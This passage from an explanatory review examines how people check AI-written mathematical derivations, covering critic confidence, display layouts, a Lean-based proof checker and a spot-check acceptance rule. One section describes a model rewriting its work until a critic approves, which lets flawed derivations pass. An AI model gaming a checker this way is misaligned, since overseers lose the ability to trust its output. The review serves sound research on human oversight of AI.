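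But missing a flaw usually does more harm than rejecting sound work. With these numbers, reading the 98% group becomes worthwhile once letting a flaw through is about eight times as harmful as rejecting a sound derivation (49 divided by 6), ignoring the checker's time. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can handle goals other than accuracy, but an organisation would have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before choosing the cut-off.

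The critic's approval becomes less reliable when a model rewrites its work until the critic approves. In the earlier example with five attempts per derivation, the critic eventually approved 153 of the 200 flawed derivations. If sound derivations also get five attempts, the critic approves nearly all 800, so about 16% of approved derivations are flawed, up from 6.5%. A confidence percentage calibrated on first drafts would be far too high.

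Reading a sample of the confident approvals would reveal overconfidence. If the critic's 98% confidence is accurate, a checker who catches 60% of flaws should find about one flawed derivation in 100. If the true figure is 93.5%, as it was for the overconfident critic, they should find about four. The sample has to be random, and the checker shouldn't see the critic's confidence while reading.

### Layouts that make steps easier to check

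The other approach is to drop the verdict and make the derivation easier to examine. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* tested layouts without a critic. Each of 125 American undergraduates reviewed ten worked solutions to school word problems in one of four layouts, and named the faulty step whenever they judged a solution wrong.

The graph layout showed each quantity as a node, with lines linking it to the quantities calculated from it. Another layout showed the solution as simple computer code, and a third revealed the steps one at a time with coloured quantities.

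| Layout | Right judgement | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time, coloured | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The differences in time weren't significant. The paper gives the same test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are almost certainly copying errors.

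The larger problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were flawed, so a student who marked everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The layouts might have helped students understand the solutions, or just made them readier to object. The results for finding the faulty step suggest that they helped understanding, since a student can't locate an error by objecting to everything. But with only one sound solution per student, each layout has about 31 judgements of sound work, far too few to show whether false alarms rose.

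The result for the coloured layout also appears to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which coloured facts made students accept more wrong answers. Half of the answers in that experiment were right. Students who see one flawed solution after another, and must name the bad step, have good reason to use the colours to look for errors. In ordinary checking, where most derivations are sound, the same colours may encourage people to stop early.

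Each node in these graphs held a number from the problem, an intermediate value or the result. The condition x ≥ 3 is none of these, so a graph of the x + 4/x derivation could leave it out and still look complete.

The AI raters in *Justified or Just Convincing?* improved only when the display contained new information. For mathematics problems, the researchers compared the solution with others the model had produced and rewrote its justification to show the inconsistencies. The rewritten justification uses the same disagreement between runs that a confidence percentage summarizes, but it gives the reader a specific point to check. For x + 4/x, one alternative solution might start from x = 3 and reach 13/3, and the display could then prompt the reader to check which of the two values the problem permits. If every solution makes the same mistake, the comparison cannot reveal it.

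### Feedback from a formal checker

Software can also verify some steps mechanically, which is stronger evidence than another model's opinion. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets students use Lean without learning the language. A student writes a proof in ordinary English. Language models translate each step into Lean, try to prove it, and translate the result back into English. The student sees each step beside the system's reading of it, with a green mark if Lean accepted the step and an error message if it didn't.

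In the 23 sessions analysed, students from a linear algebra course submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct. The system wrongly reported an error in 11 of those 56 and called four more incomplete, a false-alarm rate of 27%. It rarely passed a flawed or incomplete proof.

Most of the remaining risk is in the translation. Of 117 wrong steps, 22 reached Lean with their meaning changed. In 12 of those, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices' dimensions no longer matched. The translator fixed the slip to produce valid Lean, so Lean could then check a step the student hadn't written. Lean couldn't verify that the minimum of x + 4/x is 4 for x ≥ 3, because that is false, but it would verify the claim if the translation said x > 0.

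Showing the translation lets the student catch this. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake by noticing that the system's version of a step differed from what they had written. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the steps whose meaning had changed and on 99% of the wrong feedback. One student said that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to be sure of a whole proof.

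In three cases students didn't notice that the translation had changed a step's meaning, usually because the step was marked green, and each time their next revision made no progress. Students tended to work on the steps with error messages first. Guo and colleagues had tried to prevent such oversights by making students confirm "this is what I meant" for every step before submitting. But students mostly left this until all the errors were gone, and by then a mistranslated step could already have sent them in the wrong direction.

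Students became more confident after they had compared the steps with the translations, not as soon as the whole proof got a green mark. A checker ought to respond this way. But these students were checking their own proofs and knew what each step was supposed to mean. Someone checking a stranger's derivation doesn't know this, and may find it harder to notice that the translation has changed the meaning. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors students would have found alone.

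### Answers that count only through checks

Zhang and colleagues, whose conference-schedule example shows how random spot checks work, propose a stricter rule. The AI can output anything, but none of its output counts in favour of the claim until a person has checked it and knows how likely that check is to expose a false claim.

The rule keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person performs it correctly, and c the lowest chance that they do perform it correctly. Then a false claim passes with probability at most

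q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄. One failed check rejects the claim. The person accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to run, and rejects if they run out of time first. For a false claim, each check has at most a q̄ chance of multiplying the score by 1/q̄ and otherwise sends it to zero, so on average the score can't grow. It follows that the chance of its ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, however cleverly the AI answers.

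Whether a check is worth a person's time depends partly on how likely it is to expose an error. Suppose the acceptable risk of missing an error is 5%. If at least one of 20 steps is false, reading a step at random has at least a 5% chance of finding an error. Some random tests expose a false claim at least half the time. Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether the matrix product AB equals C. The person multiplies B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times the original column.

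| Check | Passes needed if done perfectly | Passes needed if done correctly 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One random step out of 20 | 59 | 66 |
| A test that exposes errors half the time | 5 | 6 |

Sampling steps at random would make no sense here, since the person could check the whole derivation by reading 20 steps. Tests that each examine the whole claim take much less work. But if every slip made a check fail, someone who does each check correctly 90% of the time would accept a true claim after six checks only 53% of the time. The scheme therefore needs checks that are easy to do correctly, such as comparing two numbers, rather than judgements about whether a step follows.

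The person also has to settle the list of things to check before the AI's answers can influence it. The list must include the problem's conditions as well as the derivation's lines, or the guarantee won't cover an error like the one in the x + 4/x derivation.

This work is theoretical and involved no human participants. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. Few derivations have a test as good as Freivalds', and someone has to establish how often a check would catch an error before its result can count as evidence.

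### When silence means approval

If a critic shows only the steps it suspects, a checker who knows how the display works can read a blank screen as a verdict of "correct". In the example of 1,000 derivations, the checker would see no flag on 770, of which 6.5% are flawed. Marking the same 770 "correct" would give the checker exactly the same information.

Agarwal and colleagues base their method on the assumption that a signal affects people's accuracy only through the probability it implies. Their forecasts came within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies. But every signal in their experiment was a percentage, so they didn't test whether people treat a missing flag like a stated approval.

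People might check a little more when the critic gives no verdict than when it says "correct", because they have nothing to cite in defence of their own judgment. Evidence from other fields is discouraging, though. Skitka's students missed events when their aid gave no alert, and film readers can do worse when mammography software fails to mark a cancer. Guo and colleagues' students neglected the steps without error messages, although those steps also carried a green mark.

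The critic could name the weakest step in every derivation, whether or not it suspects an error, so that the checker never sees a blank screen and always has somewhere to start. Saunders and colleagues' raters, who saw critiques of every summary, found more planted flaws but also became stricter. For derivations, at least 800 of the 1,000 named steps would contain no flaw, and checkers would soon learn to dismiss the critic's warnings, as reviewers dismissed many of CriticGPT's comments. A critic that has missed the flaw may also name the wrong step, as the mammography software sometimes marked the wrong part of a film.

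The prompt could instead be the same for every derivation of a given type. For example, every claimed minimum would come with the first-pass form's question about which permitted value attains it. Because the question always appears, the checker can't infer the critic's opinion from it. But someone who knows the mathematics has to write the questions in advance, and the questions won't cover flaws that person didn't foresee.
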